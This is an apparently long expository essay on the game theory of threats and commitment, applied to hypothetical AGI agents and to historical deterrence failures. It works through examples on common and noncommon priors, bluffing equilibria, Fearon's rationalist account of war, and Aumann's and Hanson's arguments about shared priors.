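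In the example, player 1 is a Prisoner's Dilemma type and is certain that player 2 is one too. Player 2 is a Chicken type and is certain that player 1 is also a Chicken type. These beliefs cannot come from a common prior that gives any probability to the two types meeting, because player 1 would then have to consider it possible that player 2 is a Chicken type. The players in a simple hypergame therefore have an extreme form of noncommon priors, in which each player gives zero probability to the situation they are in.

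Sasaki objects that the conversion works only if the agents are aware of every possibility that matters. A Target that has judged commitment devices very unlikely and a Target that has never thought of them will both refuse to pay, but only the first has an estimate to compare with the Threatener's. The second can't form one until it learns that such devices exist. Somebody may tell it, or it may find out by watching a device carry out a threat, in which case it can revise its view of the game only for later encounters.

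Trencsenyi and colleagues illustrate this kind of ignorance with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player has never heard of scissors. Paper seems unbeatable to that player, who is therefore vulnerable to the one move they don't know about. Bennett calls the result strategic surprise. In their survey, they liken the example to Bennett and Dando's well-known 1979 hypergame study of the fall of France. In a later article, *The arms race as a hypergame*, Bennett and Dando (1982) set out several simple models of the arms race between the nuclear powers, based on different perceptions that might explain how the countries behaved.

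### Misperception between states

Clifton also compares his problem with misperception in international relations, and suggests that many cases of misperception might be modelled as false beliefs about others' priors. *Deterrence and Perception* (winter 1982–83), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, examines what happens when states misjudge how their threats look to the other side. Jervis wrote that a threat deters when the other state expects the punishment to outweigh what it would gain by acting. This depends on how severe and how likely it thinks the punishment would be, so deterrence can go wrong if the two sides have different beliefs about either. These are the same two quantities the Target multiplies in Clifton's model.

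Jervis found that leaders seldom try to see their own actions as an opponent would. They know that other states' intentions are hard to read, but they assume that their own are obvious. They are also much more confident about what the other side perceives than their evidence justifies, although Jervis remarked that one might expect every government to have an office for reconstructing its opponents' view of the world. In the model, this would be a Threatener that treats $p_{Th}$ as certain when it should consider a wide range of values.

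Jervis's clearest examples are from the Second World War. Japan's leaders knew that attacking Pearl Harbor would mean war with the United States, but many of them expected a limited war, after which the Americans would accept a settlement that left Japan in control of East Asia. Hitler expected Britain and France to fight in September 1939 but doubted that they would go on once Poland was beaten. The threat of a long war fought to the end should have deterred both, but neither found it credible enough. British and American leaders knew their own outlook so well that they thought everyone else must know it too. Jervis suggests that if they had understood the other side's expectations, they could at least have tried to change them. President Roosevelt, for example, could have stressed that Americans had a tradition of fighting only unlimited wars.

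These cases support one part of Clifton's model better than the rest. One side discounted a threat that the other thought obvious, and the war that followed was terrible for both. However, the United States did not commit to fight on the basis of an estimate of Japan's credence and an expectation that Japan would give in. Once attacked, it hardly needed a commitment device. We also can't easily determine whether the two sides had different priors or had simply seen different evidence, since the historical record mostly shows what leaders believed at the time, and seldom what they would have believed with the other side's information. And because Jervis looked mainly at threats that had misfired, we cannot use his examples to estimate how often states misjudge one another without harm.

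In other cases, the threatening state was wrong about what the other side valued. When Theodore Roosevelt warned the factions in a Cuban conflict that he would send in troops if they raided American property, both factions thought an intervention would help them, so they began harassing Americans. Making the threat more credible could not have made it work, because its targets wanted the punishment. In the 1960s, American officials worked hard to make their threats against North Vietnam believable, but the North was willing to fight the threatened war rather than concede. If a Target loses 12 by giving in and 10 if the threat is carried out, its critical risk is 1.2. Since no credence can be higher than 1, it will refuse even if it is certain that the threat is real.

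Jervis thought that misjudgements of value were probably less important than misjudgements of credibility, but he admitted that scholars knew remarkably little about how states judge credibility. He considered a poker player who has just been caught bluffing. The others may call the next bet because they think the player bluffs a lot, or they may fold because they think the player must know that another bluff would be unsafe. Similarly, a Threatener that has backed down once might commit to a new threat because it expects its next Target to think it wouldn't risk another bluff, while the Target concludes from the same event that the Threatener bluffs a lot.

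China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 comes close to a first-level hypergame, because neither side knew that the other saw the situation differently. China feared that if the United States conquered North Korea, it would go on to threaten China. American leaders had no such plan and thought everyone could see this. They didn't realize China believed that staying out would drastically erode its position, so they underestimated how strong a threat they would need to keep it out. They also never seriously weighed what they would lose by making concessions, because they expected deterrence to work.

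States can also err in the other direction and give way to a threat that hardly exists. Throughout the 1930s, British leaders feared that Germany would destroy London from the air at the start of a war. They overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25, mostly by extrapolating from a few raids in the First World War. Germany had built its air force mainly to support ground troops and had no plans or aircraft for such a campaign. Germany encouraged the fear by exaggerating its strength, but Jervis attributes most of it to the British themselves. The Royal Air Force owed its independence to the belief that bombing could decide wars. The forecasts also gave those who wanted to appease Hitler an argument for conciliation, and their opponents an argument for rearmament. Because the mistake was useful to so many people, Jervis does not think pointing it out would have been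 enough to correct it.

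## Does a common prior prevent threats from being carried out?

Clifton wrote that if both agents assign the same probability to the Threatener being a Commitment type, the execution of threats is "always avoided". This holds in his model because both agents compare that probability with the Target's critical risk of 0.1. The Target gives in if the probability is higher, and if it is lower, the Threatener knows that the Target would refuse and makes no threat.

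The claim depends on assuming that the Target learns nothing from hearing the threat and that the Threatener knows exactly what the Target would lose. In his post, Clifton does not work out what happens without these assumptions, but doing so takes only small additions to his model. In the calculations below, both agents have the same accurate prior, and each knows that the other has it. As before, if the Target gives in, the Target loses 1 and the Threatener gains 1. If the threat is carried out, the Target loses 10 and the Threatener loses 2.

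### Learning from the threat

A Target that hears a threat can ask what sort of agent would make it. Let $p$ be the common prior that the Threatener is a Commitment type. Suppose a Commitment type makes the threat with probability $c$, and a Non-Commitment type makes it, as a bluff, with probability $b$. By Bayes' rule, the Target's credence that it faces a Commitment type is then

$$\frac{p\,c}{p\,c + (1-p)\,b}.$$

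If both types threaten equally often, the threat is uninformative and the Target's credence stays at $p$, as in Clifton's model. If Non-Commitment types threaten less often than Commitment types, the threat raises the credence. Suppose the prior is 0.05 and Commitment types always threaten. A Target that expects 30% of Non-Commitment types to bluff reaches a credence of 0.15 and gives in, while one that expects 70% to bluff reaches only 0.07 and refuses.

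Two agents can share a prior about types and still disagree about how seriously the Target will take a threat if they expect different amounts of bluffing. This disagreement cannot happen in equilibrium, where each agent correctly anticipates the other's strategy.

### If bluffing costs nothing

A Non-Commitment type gains 1 if the Target gives in and loses nothing if the Target refuses, because it can drop a failed threat. It will therefore bluff whenever there is any chance of success. A Commitment type loses 2 if the Target refuses, so it needs the Target to give in at least two times in three to avoid an expected loss.

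Suppose the prior is below 0.1. Commitment types would threaten only if the Target gave in at least two thirds of the time. But then every Non-Commitment type would threaten too, and a threat could not raise the Target's credence above the prior, so the Target would refuse. The Commitment types would then regret their threats. In equilibrium, therefore, Commitment types make no threats, and Clifton's claim holds.

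If the prior is 0.3, the game has three kinds of equilibrium:

| | How often Commitment types threaten | How often the Target gives in | Encounters that end in execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone threatens and the Target pays** | Always | Always | None |
| **The Target ignores threats** | Never | Never | None |
| **Mixed** | 26% of the time | Two thirds of the time | 2.6% |

When everyone threatens, the Target's credence that it faces a Commitment type stays at 0.3, and it gives in. When the Target ignores threats, only Non-Commitment types make them, so it is right to ignore them. In the mixed equilibrium, all Non-Commitment types threaten, and just enough Commitment types do (about 26%) to bring the Target's credence down to 0.1. At that credence, the Target is indifferent between giving in and refusing. It gives in two thirds of the time, which makes Commitment types indifferent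 between threatening and not threatening. A threat is carried out only if a Commitment type makes it and the Target refuses, so the probability is 0.3 × 0.26 × 1/3, or about 2.6%.

The mixed equilibrium is fragile. If the Target became slightly more willing to give in, every Commitment type would threaten. The Target would then have a better reason to pay, and the agents would move to the equilibrium in which everyone threatens. A worse danger is that the agents follow different equilibria. Suppose the Threatener expects the Target to pay, while the Target assumes that only bluffers make threats. Every Commitment type then threatens, every Target refuses, and 30% of encounters end with the threat being carried out. This happens even though both agents know they share a prior of 0.3, because a common prior does not solve the equilibrium selection problem.

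Clifton avoids it by having both agents apply the same rule: whenever the prior is above the critical risk, the Threatener commits and the Target gives in. This rule selects the equilibrium in which everyone threatens and the Target gives in. The agents therefore have to agree on how to play as well as on what to believe.

### If a failed bluff is costly

Bluffing usually risks a penalty. Suppose a Non-Commitment type loses 4 if the Target refuses, perhaps because the Target reports it to the police, and that it cannot carry out the threat. If it could, the penalty would bind it like the deposit with a lawyer. *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes by Slantchev (2014), calls the use of such binding penalties "tying hands". For example, a leader who publicly promises not to back down can make backing down so humiliating that they would prefer even a war they did not want.

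Suppose the prior is 0.05, which is below the critical risk. When bluffing carried no penalty, Commitment types stayed silent at this prior. Now that it does, a threat is worthwhile for a Non-Commitment type only if the Target gives in at least 80% of the time, while a Commitment type still needs only two thirds. As the Target becomes less likely to give in, Non-Commitment types stop threatening first, so a threat is stronger evidence of commitment than before.

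If every Non-Commitment type bluffed, the Target's credence would stay at 0.05 and it would refuse. If none did, the Target would be sure that any threat was real and would pay, so bluffing would be profitable again. In equilibrium, just enough of them bluff to bring the Target's credence to 0.1:

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95\,b} = 0.1, \quad \text{so } b \approx 0.47.$$

The Target must give in often enough to make bluffers indifferent. If it gives in with probability $g$, a bluff is worth $g - 4(1-g)$, which is zero when $g$ is 0.8.

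In a thousand encounters, 50 Threateners are Commitment types, and all of them threaten. Of the other 950, 450 bluff. The Target gives in to 400 of these 500 threats and refuses 90 bluffs and 10 real threats, so threats are carried out in 1% of encounters. Individual Targets don't have to choose at random, as long as one in five refuses and the Threatener can't tell which ones will.

There is also an equilibrium in which nobody threatens, because the Target would take any threat for a bluff. That belief is hard to defend, since Commitment types have more to gain from threatening than bluffers do. Slantchev calls a similar belief in his game strange.

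A larger penalty for failed bluffs reduces executions because the Target gives in more often. If the penalty is 9 instead of 4, the Target gives in 90% of the time and executions fall to 0.5% of encounters. Non-Commitment types still bluff 47% of the time, because that figure depends only on the prior and the critical risk. When the prior is 0.05, a penalty below 2 also prevents executions. Bluffers would then be more willing than Commitment types to risk making a threat, so the Target would not believe threats and Commitment types would not make them. A moderate penalty can therefore cause executions that would not happen if bluffing carried no penalty.

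Slantchev found the same pattern in a game between a challenger, which may escalate a dispute, and a defender, which may resist. If the defender resists, a tough challenger fights and a weak one backs down. With a prior of 0.4 that the challenger is tough, weak challengers escalate one time in six, the defender resists half of all escalations, and war breaks out in 20% of disputes. Slantchev then has escalation reduce the challenger's payoff, whatever happens afterwards, by 7 if it is weak and 5 if it is tough. Weak challengers escalate as often as before, but the defender resists only 15% of escalations and the risk of war falls to 6%. If the reduction for a weak challenger is 11, more than it gains by winning, only tough challengers escalate, the defender gives in, and there is no war.

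### If the Target has private information

The Threatener may also be unsure how much the Target would lose if the threat were carried out. Suppose the prior is 0.3 and bluffing is again free. Four in five Targets would lose 10, so their critical risk is 0.1. The remaining fifth are prepared for the attack and would lose only about 1.7, so their critical risk is 0.6. Both agents know these proportions, but only the Target knows which kind it is.

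If all Threateners threaten, every Target has a credence of 0.3 that the Threatener is a Commitment type. Ordinary Targets give in and prepared ones refuse, so Targets give in four times in five. As before, this makes a threat worth 0.4 to a Commitment type, so it threatens, and it has to execute one threat in five. Overall, threats are executed in 6% of encounters.

Neither side has made a mistake. This time the Threatener knows the Target's credence exactly, and the only thing it doesn't know is the Target's loss.

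A Threatener that could choose its demand could avoid this by asking for less. At a credence of 0.3, a prepared Target will pay up to 0.5 to avoid a loss of 1.7, so a demand just under 0.5 would always succeed. But an ordinary Target will pay up to 3, and a Commitment type that demands just under 3 expects about 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2, four times as much as from the safe demand. A larger demand brings in more from each Target that pays, but more Targets refuse. The Threatener would choose the safe demand only if it thought that more than half of all Targets were prepared.

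Prepared Targets would like the Threatener to know that they are prepared. But if saying so were enough to get a lower demand, ordinary Targets would say it too, so the Threatener has no reason to believe it.

### How Fearon explained war

Some wars may start in the same way. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders would fight when war is destructive and some settlement would leave both sides better off. He accepted Harsanyi's view that rational agents with the same information have the same beliefs, so his explanation does not use differing priors.

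In Fearon's model, state A decides how much of a disputed territory to seize, and state B either accepts this or goes to war. A does not know how costly B would find a war. Suppose both agree that A would win half the time, the whole territory is worth 1 to each of them, and a war would cost A 0.1. As far as A knows, B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4. A can safely take half the territory, because B can't expect more than the other half by fighting. If A takes 0.65 instead, B will fight if its cost is below 0.15, which has a probability of 37.5%. A's expected utility is then

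$$0.625 \times 0.65 + 0.375 \times (0.5 - 0.1) \approx 0.56,$$

which is the most it can get. A therefore accepts a risk of war of more than one in three to gain about 0.06 over the safe choice. In this example, A would play safe only if a war would cost it at least 0.4. Fearon proved that under broad conditions there is always some risk of war if A's own costs are low enough.

Private information alone does not fully explain the war, since A could ask B whether it would fight. Fearon argues that B has an incentive to misrepresent its resolve. If A took less whenever B sounded determined, B would always sound determined, and A would learn nothing. He showed that if B loses nothing by talking and A does not choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war stays the same.

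Fearon's main illustration is the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin. Russia would have had reason to issue it even if it did not intend to fight, and three days earlier the German foreign secretary had told his ambassador in London to expect bluster from St. Petersburg. The German chancellor, meanwhile, concealed how strongly he supported Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. Fearon suggests that, as a result, the British foreign secretary may not have realized until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning.

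This explains why Germany could discount Russia's warnings, but it doesn't show that the two governments had a common prior. German leaders may also have started with too low an estimate of Russian resolve, and the warnings were too weak as evidence to correct it. Private information and differing priors can combine in this way.

States can make their warnings more believable by mobilizing troops, signing alliances or staking their leaders' political future on them. But a signal is informative only if a less determined state would hesitate to send it, and the risk of starting a war is a strong reason to hesitate. Fearon concluded that these signals do not generally remove the danger of war and may even increase it.

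Models of this kind predict how often conflict will happen but not when. In the example with prepared Targets, the Threatener makes the same choice in encounters that end in execution as in those that end in payment. *War Is in the Error Term* similarly argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

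Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, objects that explanations based on private information often fit long conflicts poorly and give an odd reading of some historical cases. The threat model has the same limitation. The Threatener learns from a single refusal that it has met a prepared Target, so the model suits a single threat better than a struggle that lasts for years.

### Causes of conflict in and out of equilibrium

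The series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) extended Fearon's approach to AGIs, hypothetical AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level. One of its posts, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, lists the ways rational agents can reach an outcome when they would all have preferred another. "Rational" here means only that each agent maximizes expected utility given its own beliefs.

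The post separates conflicts that can occur in equilibrium from those that arise because the agents do not know each other's strategies.

| Cause of conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| **Compatible with equilibrium** | |
| Private information that agents can't or won't disclose | One country attacks because it thinks the other will probably give up quickly |
| Inability to commit to peace | A rising country can't promise not to exploit its future strength |
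| A prize that agents can neither divide nor allocate by lottery | Two countries claim the same holy site |
| Playing a bad equilibrium when a better one exists | Two hunters each chase a hare when together they could catch a stag |
| **Incompatible with equilibrium** | |
| Miscoordination | Each player in Chicken expects the other to give way |
| Fear of agents that punish cooperation | An agent refuses to cooperate because it thinks cooperating would provoke the other |

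Clifton and colleagues argue informally that this list is complete except for a few implausible cases. They consider the last cause implausible too, but their assumptions do not rule it out. Fearon leaves out miscoordination because he assumes that agents find an efficient equilibrium if one exists. Powell would shorten the list, since he treats indivisible prizes as a commitment problem.

In the examples with costly bluffs and prepared Targets, the Threatener carries out threats because some information is private. In the mixed equilibrium with free bluffing, it does so because the agents play a bad equilibrium when better ones exist. When the Threatener and Target follow different equilibria, the cause is miscoordination.

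Noncommon priors are not on the list, which classifies conflicts by what agents know about each other's strategies and what they can do, not by where their beliefs came from. Differing priors can contribute to conflict under more than one heading. In Clifton's original example, the Threatener expects the Target to give in and is wrong about its strategy, so the agents are out of equilibrium, and the closest heading is miscoordination.

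Differing priors can also lead to threats being carried out in equilibrium. Suppose the Threatener believes that one Target in five is prepared, while the Target's developer believes that half are. Each side knows the other's belief, and the Threatener knows that the Target will refuse if prepared and pay otherwise. The Threatener expects to gain 0.4 from a demand of 1, so it commits to the threat. If the developer is right, half of the Threatener's committed threats are carried out, and it loses 0.5 per threat on average. It would have made no threat if it had shared the developer's prior. Execution in this case is classed under private information, even though the difference in priors caused it.

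### What differing priors add

Threats can be carried out even when agents share a prior, as the examples with costly bluffs and prepared Targets show. Differing priors do not always lead to threats being carried out, since both agents' estimates may fall on the same side of the critical risk, and they can even prevent it. If one Target in five is prepared but the Threatener thinks half are, it makes no threat. With an accurate prior, it would have made threats and had to carry out one in five.

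Differing priors remove a limit on how often threats are carried out. A Commitment type threatens only if it expects the Target to give in at least two thirds of the time, so if its expectations are accurate, at most one in three committed threats is carried out. The limit is higher for a Threatener that loses less by carrying out its threat. But if the Threatener wrongly expects the Target to give in, there is no limit. In Clifton's example, every committed threat is carried out.

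The two cases also have different remedies. In Clifton's example, the Threatener would drop its plan if it learned the Target's credence. The Threatener that faces prepared Targets already knows their credence, so it would need to learn what each one stands to lose. Ordinary Targets have a reason to lie about that.

The limit also depends on the prior being accurate, and a shared prior can be inaccurate. If both agents believe that one Target in five is prepared when nine in ten are, the Threatener will carry out 90% of the threats it commits to. Agents that know they have a common prior, and that play the same equilibrium, can be wrong about the world but not about each other's beliefs. In Clifton's model, the Threatener could be wrong only about the Target's belief.

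## Must rational agents share a prior?

If rationality required all agents to have the same prior, at least one of Clifton's two agents would be irrational whenever their priors differed, and better reasoning might be enough to stop threats from being carried out. Economists usually trace this requirement to Harsanyi. His 1967 and 1968 papers contain a method for describing beliefs and an assumption about where beliefs come from, but the method works without the assumption.

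### Types without a common prior

Harsanyi avoided an infinite regress of beliefs about beliefs by letting a player's type determine both what it wants and what it believes about the other players' types. A player's beliefs about the others' types then determine its beliefs about their beliefs. Suppose a nervous Target has a credence of 0.3 that it faces a Commitment type, while a calm Target has a credence of 0.05. A Threatener that thinks 60% of Targets are nervous therefore has a credence of 0.6 that the Target's credence is 0.3. This construction does not require the two agents to have a common prior.

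A common prior exists only if a single lottery over types could have produced every type's beliefs. Harsanyi called such beliefs consistent. Suppose two firms each have either high or low costs. Whatever its own costs, firm 1 thinks firm 2 is equally likely to have either, and a low-cost firm 2 thinks the same about firm 1. Any lottery behind these beliefs must make all four combinations of costs equally likely, so a high-cost firm 2 must also think firm 1 is equally likely to have either. If it instead thinks firm 1 has low costs with probability 3/4, no single lottery could have produced the firms' beliefs, even though that belief is not odd on its own.

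Selten suggested a version of the model that can handle inconsistent beliefs. It treats every type as a separate player, so the dispute over fighting and yielding would have three players: player 1, a strong player 2 and a weak player 2. All three choose what to do, and chance then selects which player 2 takes part. Each needs only its own beliefs to choose, so they can disagree about the odds.

In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968), Harsanyi recommended using a consistent model unless there was a special reason not to. He also defended a stronger claim about rationality, which Aumann summarized in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) as the view that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Aumann called this the Harsanyi doctrine.

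### The agreement theorem

Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their credences in some claim are common knowledge, then those credences are equal. This holds even if they have seen different evidence.

His paper includes an example with four equally likely states, such as the faces of a four-sided die. Ann learns whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is a 4. Each knows what the other can learn. The number is in fact 1, and both consider the claim that it is 1 or 4. Ann knows it is 1 or 2, so her credence is 1/2. Bob knows it is 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3.

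Ann and Bob can each work out the other's credence, and they still disagree. This is possible because the credences are not common knowledge. For all Bob knows, the number is 3, and then Ann would be unsure whether he had seen a 4.

Now suppose they take turns announcing their credences. Ann says 1/2, and Bob learns nothing, since she would have said so whatever the number was. Bob says 1/3, from which Ann could infer that the number isn't 4, but she knew that already. When Ann says 1/2 again, Bob can rule out 3, because if the number had been 3, his own announcement would have ruled out 4 for Ann and her credence would have fallen to 0. That leaves 1 and 2, so Bob raises his credence to 1/2. They now agree, although neither has told the other what they saw.

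The proof is short. Let $A$ be the claim and $P$ the smallest set of possibilities that is common knowledge. Ann's information divides $P$ into pieces $P_j$, and her credence must be $q_1$ in all of them, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge that it is $q_1$. If $p$ is the common prior, then

$$p(A \cap P) = \sum_j p(A \cap P_j) = q_1 \sum_j p(P_j) = q_1\, p(P).$$

The same reasoning for Bob gives $p(A \cap P) = q_2\, p(P)$, so $q_1 = q_2$. If Ann and Bob had different priors, each equation would contain a different $p$, and their credences could differ.

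Even if the Threatener and the Target share a prior, the Target can go on doubting that the Threatener has bound itself. The Threatener knows whether it has, and Aumann's theorem implies only that the two could not have common knowledge that the Threatener is certain and the Target doubts it. As Aumann noted, announcing credences makes them common knowledge only if the two people trust each other, and the Target has good reason to think the Threatener would lie about being bound.

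People seem to disagree openly and sincerely. Aumann admitted that this might count as evidence against the Harsanyi doctrine, but he did not think it was conclusive, since people who respect each other may still suspect each other of bias in weighing evidence. *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (Morris, 1995) calls open disagreement perhaps the most compelling argument against common priors. An assumption that rules out something apparently rational people do all the time will fail to explain important features of the world.

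Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, replies that the theorem depends on more than a common prior. It must also be common knowledge which prior the two people share and that both update it by Bayes' rule. The theorem also makes assumptions about what they know about their own knowledge and whether they ever update on something false. Lederman gives examples in which slightly weakening one of these conditions allows people with a common prior to disagree openly. Scientists who have argued for decades might therefore still share a prior.

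His reply also limits how much the doctrine could help with threats. The idea that the same evidence justifies the same beliefs implies at most that rational agents share a prior, not that they know which prior it is or know that they share it. Without that knowledge, a Threatener can still misjudge a Target whose prior it shares.

### Should the same information lead to the same beliefs?

In 1987 Aumann argued that equilibrium follows from rationality when players share a prior. He showed that if players have a common prior about everything, including what each of them will do, and it is common knowledge that they all maximize expected utility, then their play forms a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, each player acts on a private signal and none could do better by ignoring it. Drivers who obey a traffic light at a crossing are in one. Clifton's Threatener and Target are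 not in equilibrium, so by Aumann's result they must lack either a common prior or common knowledge of each other's rationality.

Aumann justified the common prior by appealing to the Harsanyi doctrine. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, distinguished two interpretations of the assumption. On the first, types are just a way of writing down players' current beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. The players were never in an earlier state without private information, so it is meaningless to say that they agreed in that state. On the second, the earlier state was real. Gul thought this interpretation was distinctly non-Bayesian, and that it made both the common prior and assigning probabilities to one's own actions hard to defend.

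The objection is natural if the Threatener is a person or a state, because there was never a time when such a Threatener did not yet know whether it was the sort of agent that could bind itself. Aumann restated the doctrine in his reply to Gul, also in 1998. His restatement explains why someone might want the assumption, but it does not identify an earlier stage at which the players shared a prior.

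Morris asked why economists accept that people have personal utilities but are reluctant to accept that they have personal probabilities. In Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility, both belong to the individual decision maker, and nobody thinks two rational people must like olives equally. Unlike a taste for olives, a belief about the world can be wrong, so one of two people with different priors will turn out to be closer to the truth, but that doesn't mean the other was irrational to start with a different prior.

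Philosophers have a similar dispute about evidence. Roger White and others defend the Uniqueness Thesis, according to which a given body of evidence justifies only one attitude to any claim. Their opponents think the same evidence can permit several. Suppose two jurors have sat through the same trial and discussed it at length, and one has a credence of 0.8 that the defendant is guilty while the other has 0.6. Anyone who accepts Uniqueness must say that at least one of them has made a mistake or missed some of the evidence. That is easier to believe about a long trial than about every judgment for which evidence is scarce, and there is usually little evidence about a stranger's ability to bind itself.

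Lederman also describes a more modest position, which limits Uniqueness to particular groups and subjects. A similar education might give scientists the same prior about their own field, even if people in general do not share one. This seems plausible, but it helps little in Clifton's setting, where different developers train the agents.

The economist Hedoin suggests basing common priors on symmetric reasoning, in which people expect others to draw the same conclusions as they do. People with a shared background may often be right to reason this way. But a Threatener who does so can misjudge a Target from a different background.

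*Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* takes the idea of personal probabilities much further by giving each player its own credences about what the others will do. Many distinctions in conventional game theory then seem unimportant, including the one between two-player and many-player games. The Threatener can use such a theory to decide what to do, given its estimate of the Target's credence, but the theory provides no reason to expect that estimate to be right.

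Some economists defend the common prior on practical grounds. Hellman reports their worry that a model can produce virtually any outcome, and so explains nothing, if players may have any priors. This is a good reason for researchers to be cautious, but it has no bearing on whether agents do or should share a prior. The worry is also exaggerated, as *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* argues. Clifton's model, for example, allows any priors but still predicts exactly when the Threatener will carry out its threat.

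### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues for common priors from what an agent believes about how it got its prior, rather than from the principle that the same information justifies the same beliefs. If you discovered that an experiment on your brain had caused your firm conviction that fleas sing, you would probably think it irrational to keep believing it. Hanson thinks it may be just as irrational to be more optimistic than your sister because you happened to inherit a different gene.

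To make this precise, he imagines each agent at an earlier point, before it knows which prior it will receive. Its beliefs at that point are its pre-prior, and they include beliefs about the process that hands out priors. Hanson then imposes a condition he calls pre-rationality. An agent's prior should be what it would get by updating its pre-prior on the fact that it and the other agents received these particular priors. If $q_i$ is agent $i$'s pre-prior and $p_1, \dots, p_N$ are the priors that the agents received, then for any event $E$,

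$$q_i(E \mid p_1, \dots, p_N) = p_i(E).$$

In Hanson's example, two astronomers know the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Suppose the first has a prior of 0.7 that it is and the second has a prior of 0.4. Under the condition, the first astronomer's pre-prior must give an infinite universe a probability of 0.7 if the priors were assigned this way, and 0.4 if they were swapped. The astronomer must therefore believe that the universe is more likely to be infinite if they received the higher prior. But the genes and upbringing that shape priors do not depend on the size of the universe. If the astronomer accepts that a swap would not change the probability, the two values must be equal, so the astronomer cannot satisfy the condition with these priors.

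Each astronomer can keep their prior only by believing that it came from a more reliable process than the other's did. Hanson allows agents to have different pre-priors but concludes that agents who agree closely enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior.

The argument applies naturally to agents that somebody has built. Suppose a Threatener has a prior of 0.3 that a stranger can bind itself, but would have had a prior of 0.05 if another developer had built the Threatener. The choice of developer doesn't change how many strangers can bind themselves, so the Threatener has a reason to distrust its 0.3. But if the two developers trained their agents on different data, part of the gap may reflect different information, which Hanson treats separately from differences in priors.

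Pre-rationality is an extra condition, though, and an agent can obey every ordinary rule of probability without satisfying it. A critic might point out that a pre-prior also has to come from somewhere, and that justification has to stop eventually. The symmetry that makes the argument persuasive for siblings may also be missing between developers. A developer that tested its agent against experienced negotiators could reasonably believe that its process produces more accurate priors than a rival's. If the rival believes the same about its own process, both agents can satisfy Hanson's condition and keep different priors. The disagreement about strangers would then become one about training methods, which the developers may find easier to discuss.

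### A test for common priors

Gul objected that a common prior seems to require an earlier state that never existed. Morris, Yossi Feinberg, Dov Samet and others avoided this problem by asking whether a common prior could have produced agents' current beliefs. In a model with finitely many states, it could have unless there is a bet from which both sides expect to gain in every state.

Let $f$ be the amount that player 2 pays player 1 in each state, with a negative amount meaning that player 1 pays. The players lack a common prior exactly when some $f$ satisfies

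$$E_1[f \mid t_1] > 0 > E_2[f \mid t_2]$$

for every type $t_1$ of player 1 and every type $t_2$ of player 2. Here $E_1[f \mid t_1]$ is the payment that player 1 expects when its type is $t_1$, and $E_2[f \mid t_2]$ is the payment player 2 expects to make. Because the condition holds for all types, it is common knowledge that both players expect to gain.

The earlier example of two traders showed that a common prior rules out such bets. Samet used geometry to prove the converse, that such a bet exists whenever the players have no common prior. Player 1 would have different beliefs as each of its types, and any weighted average of these beliefs is a prior it could have started from. Its possible priors therefore form a convex set (a shape with no dents or holes), and so do player 2's. A common prior is any point that lies in both sets. If there is no such point, a flat surface can be drawn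 between the sets, and its equation gives the payments for the bet.

The test identifies disagreements that private information cannot explain. In the earlier case, the Threatener thinks one Target in five is prepared and the Target's developer thinks half are. Suppose these beliefs are common knowledge. The two could bet on a Target chosen at random, where the developer pays the Threatener 35 if the Target is unprepared and the Threatener pays the developer 65 if it is prepared. The Threatener expects to gain 0.8 × 35 − 0.2 × 65 = 15, and the developer expects to gain 0.5 × 65 − 0.5 × 35 = 15. Because both expect to gain, their beliefs are incompatible with a common prior, whatever private information they have.

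A bookmaker could charge each of them 10 to arrange this bet and make a guaranteed profit of 20. When a bookmaker can do this to a single person, philosophers and economists usually take it as a sign of irrationality, because that person has accepted a guaranteed loss. Here the Threatener and the developer lose 20 between them, but each expects to gain 5. The bookmaker can profit from them because they disagree, and it would take a further argument to show that either of them is irrational.

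Disagreements that are not common knowledge are much harder to classify. *Approximately Common Priors* (Lipman, 1995) shows that if agents agree about what is possible, a model with a common prior can exactly match any finite number of levels of their beliefs about beliefs. The Threatener's mistake in Clifton's example involves only two levels, so one can build a common-prior model that looks almost the same to the agents.

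Suppose that 10% of Targets have privately received a reassuring report about the Threatener, and both agents know how often this happens. The common prior gives these probabilities:

| | Commitment type | Non-Commitment type | Target's credence that it faces a Commitment type |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target has no report** | 27% | 63% | 0.3 |
| **Target has a reassuring report** | 0.5% | 9.5% | 0.05 |

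A Commitment type knows its own type, so it believes there is a 27 / 27.5 = 98% probability that the Target's credence is 0.3, and it commits to the threat. If it meets a Target with a credence of 0.05, the Target refuses and the Threatener carries out the threat. In this one encounter, the Threatener was almost sure that the Target's credence was 0.3 when it was 0.05. An observer might find the same mismatch if the two had different priors.

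Threats are carried out at different rates under common and differing priors. If both types of Threatener always make threats, so that the Target learns nothing from hearing one, only 1.8% of the Commitment types' threats are carried out under this common prior. If all Targets have a credence of 0.05 and the Threatener wrongly thinks nearly all of them have 0.3, every committed threat is carried out. Telling these cases apart would take a long record of similar encounters, which historians rarely have for states and developers will not have for new agents.

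The redescription fails if the Threatener is completely certain that the Target's credence is 0.3. The Threatener then gives zero probability to the situation it is in, and Lipman's result does not apply. Few sensible agents would be that certain, but a simple program that plugs its own prior into the Target's decision might be.

Hellman also showed that if two priors are almost common, meaning close enough by a suitable measure, then credences that are common knowledge must be close as well. This limits how much two people will disagree, but it is less reassuring for a Target, since even a tiny gap between credences is enough for a threat to be carried out if the critical risk falls inside it.

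### Can two agents have beliefs about each other at all?

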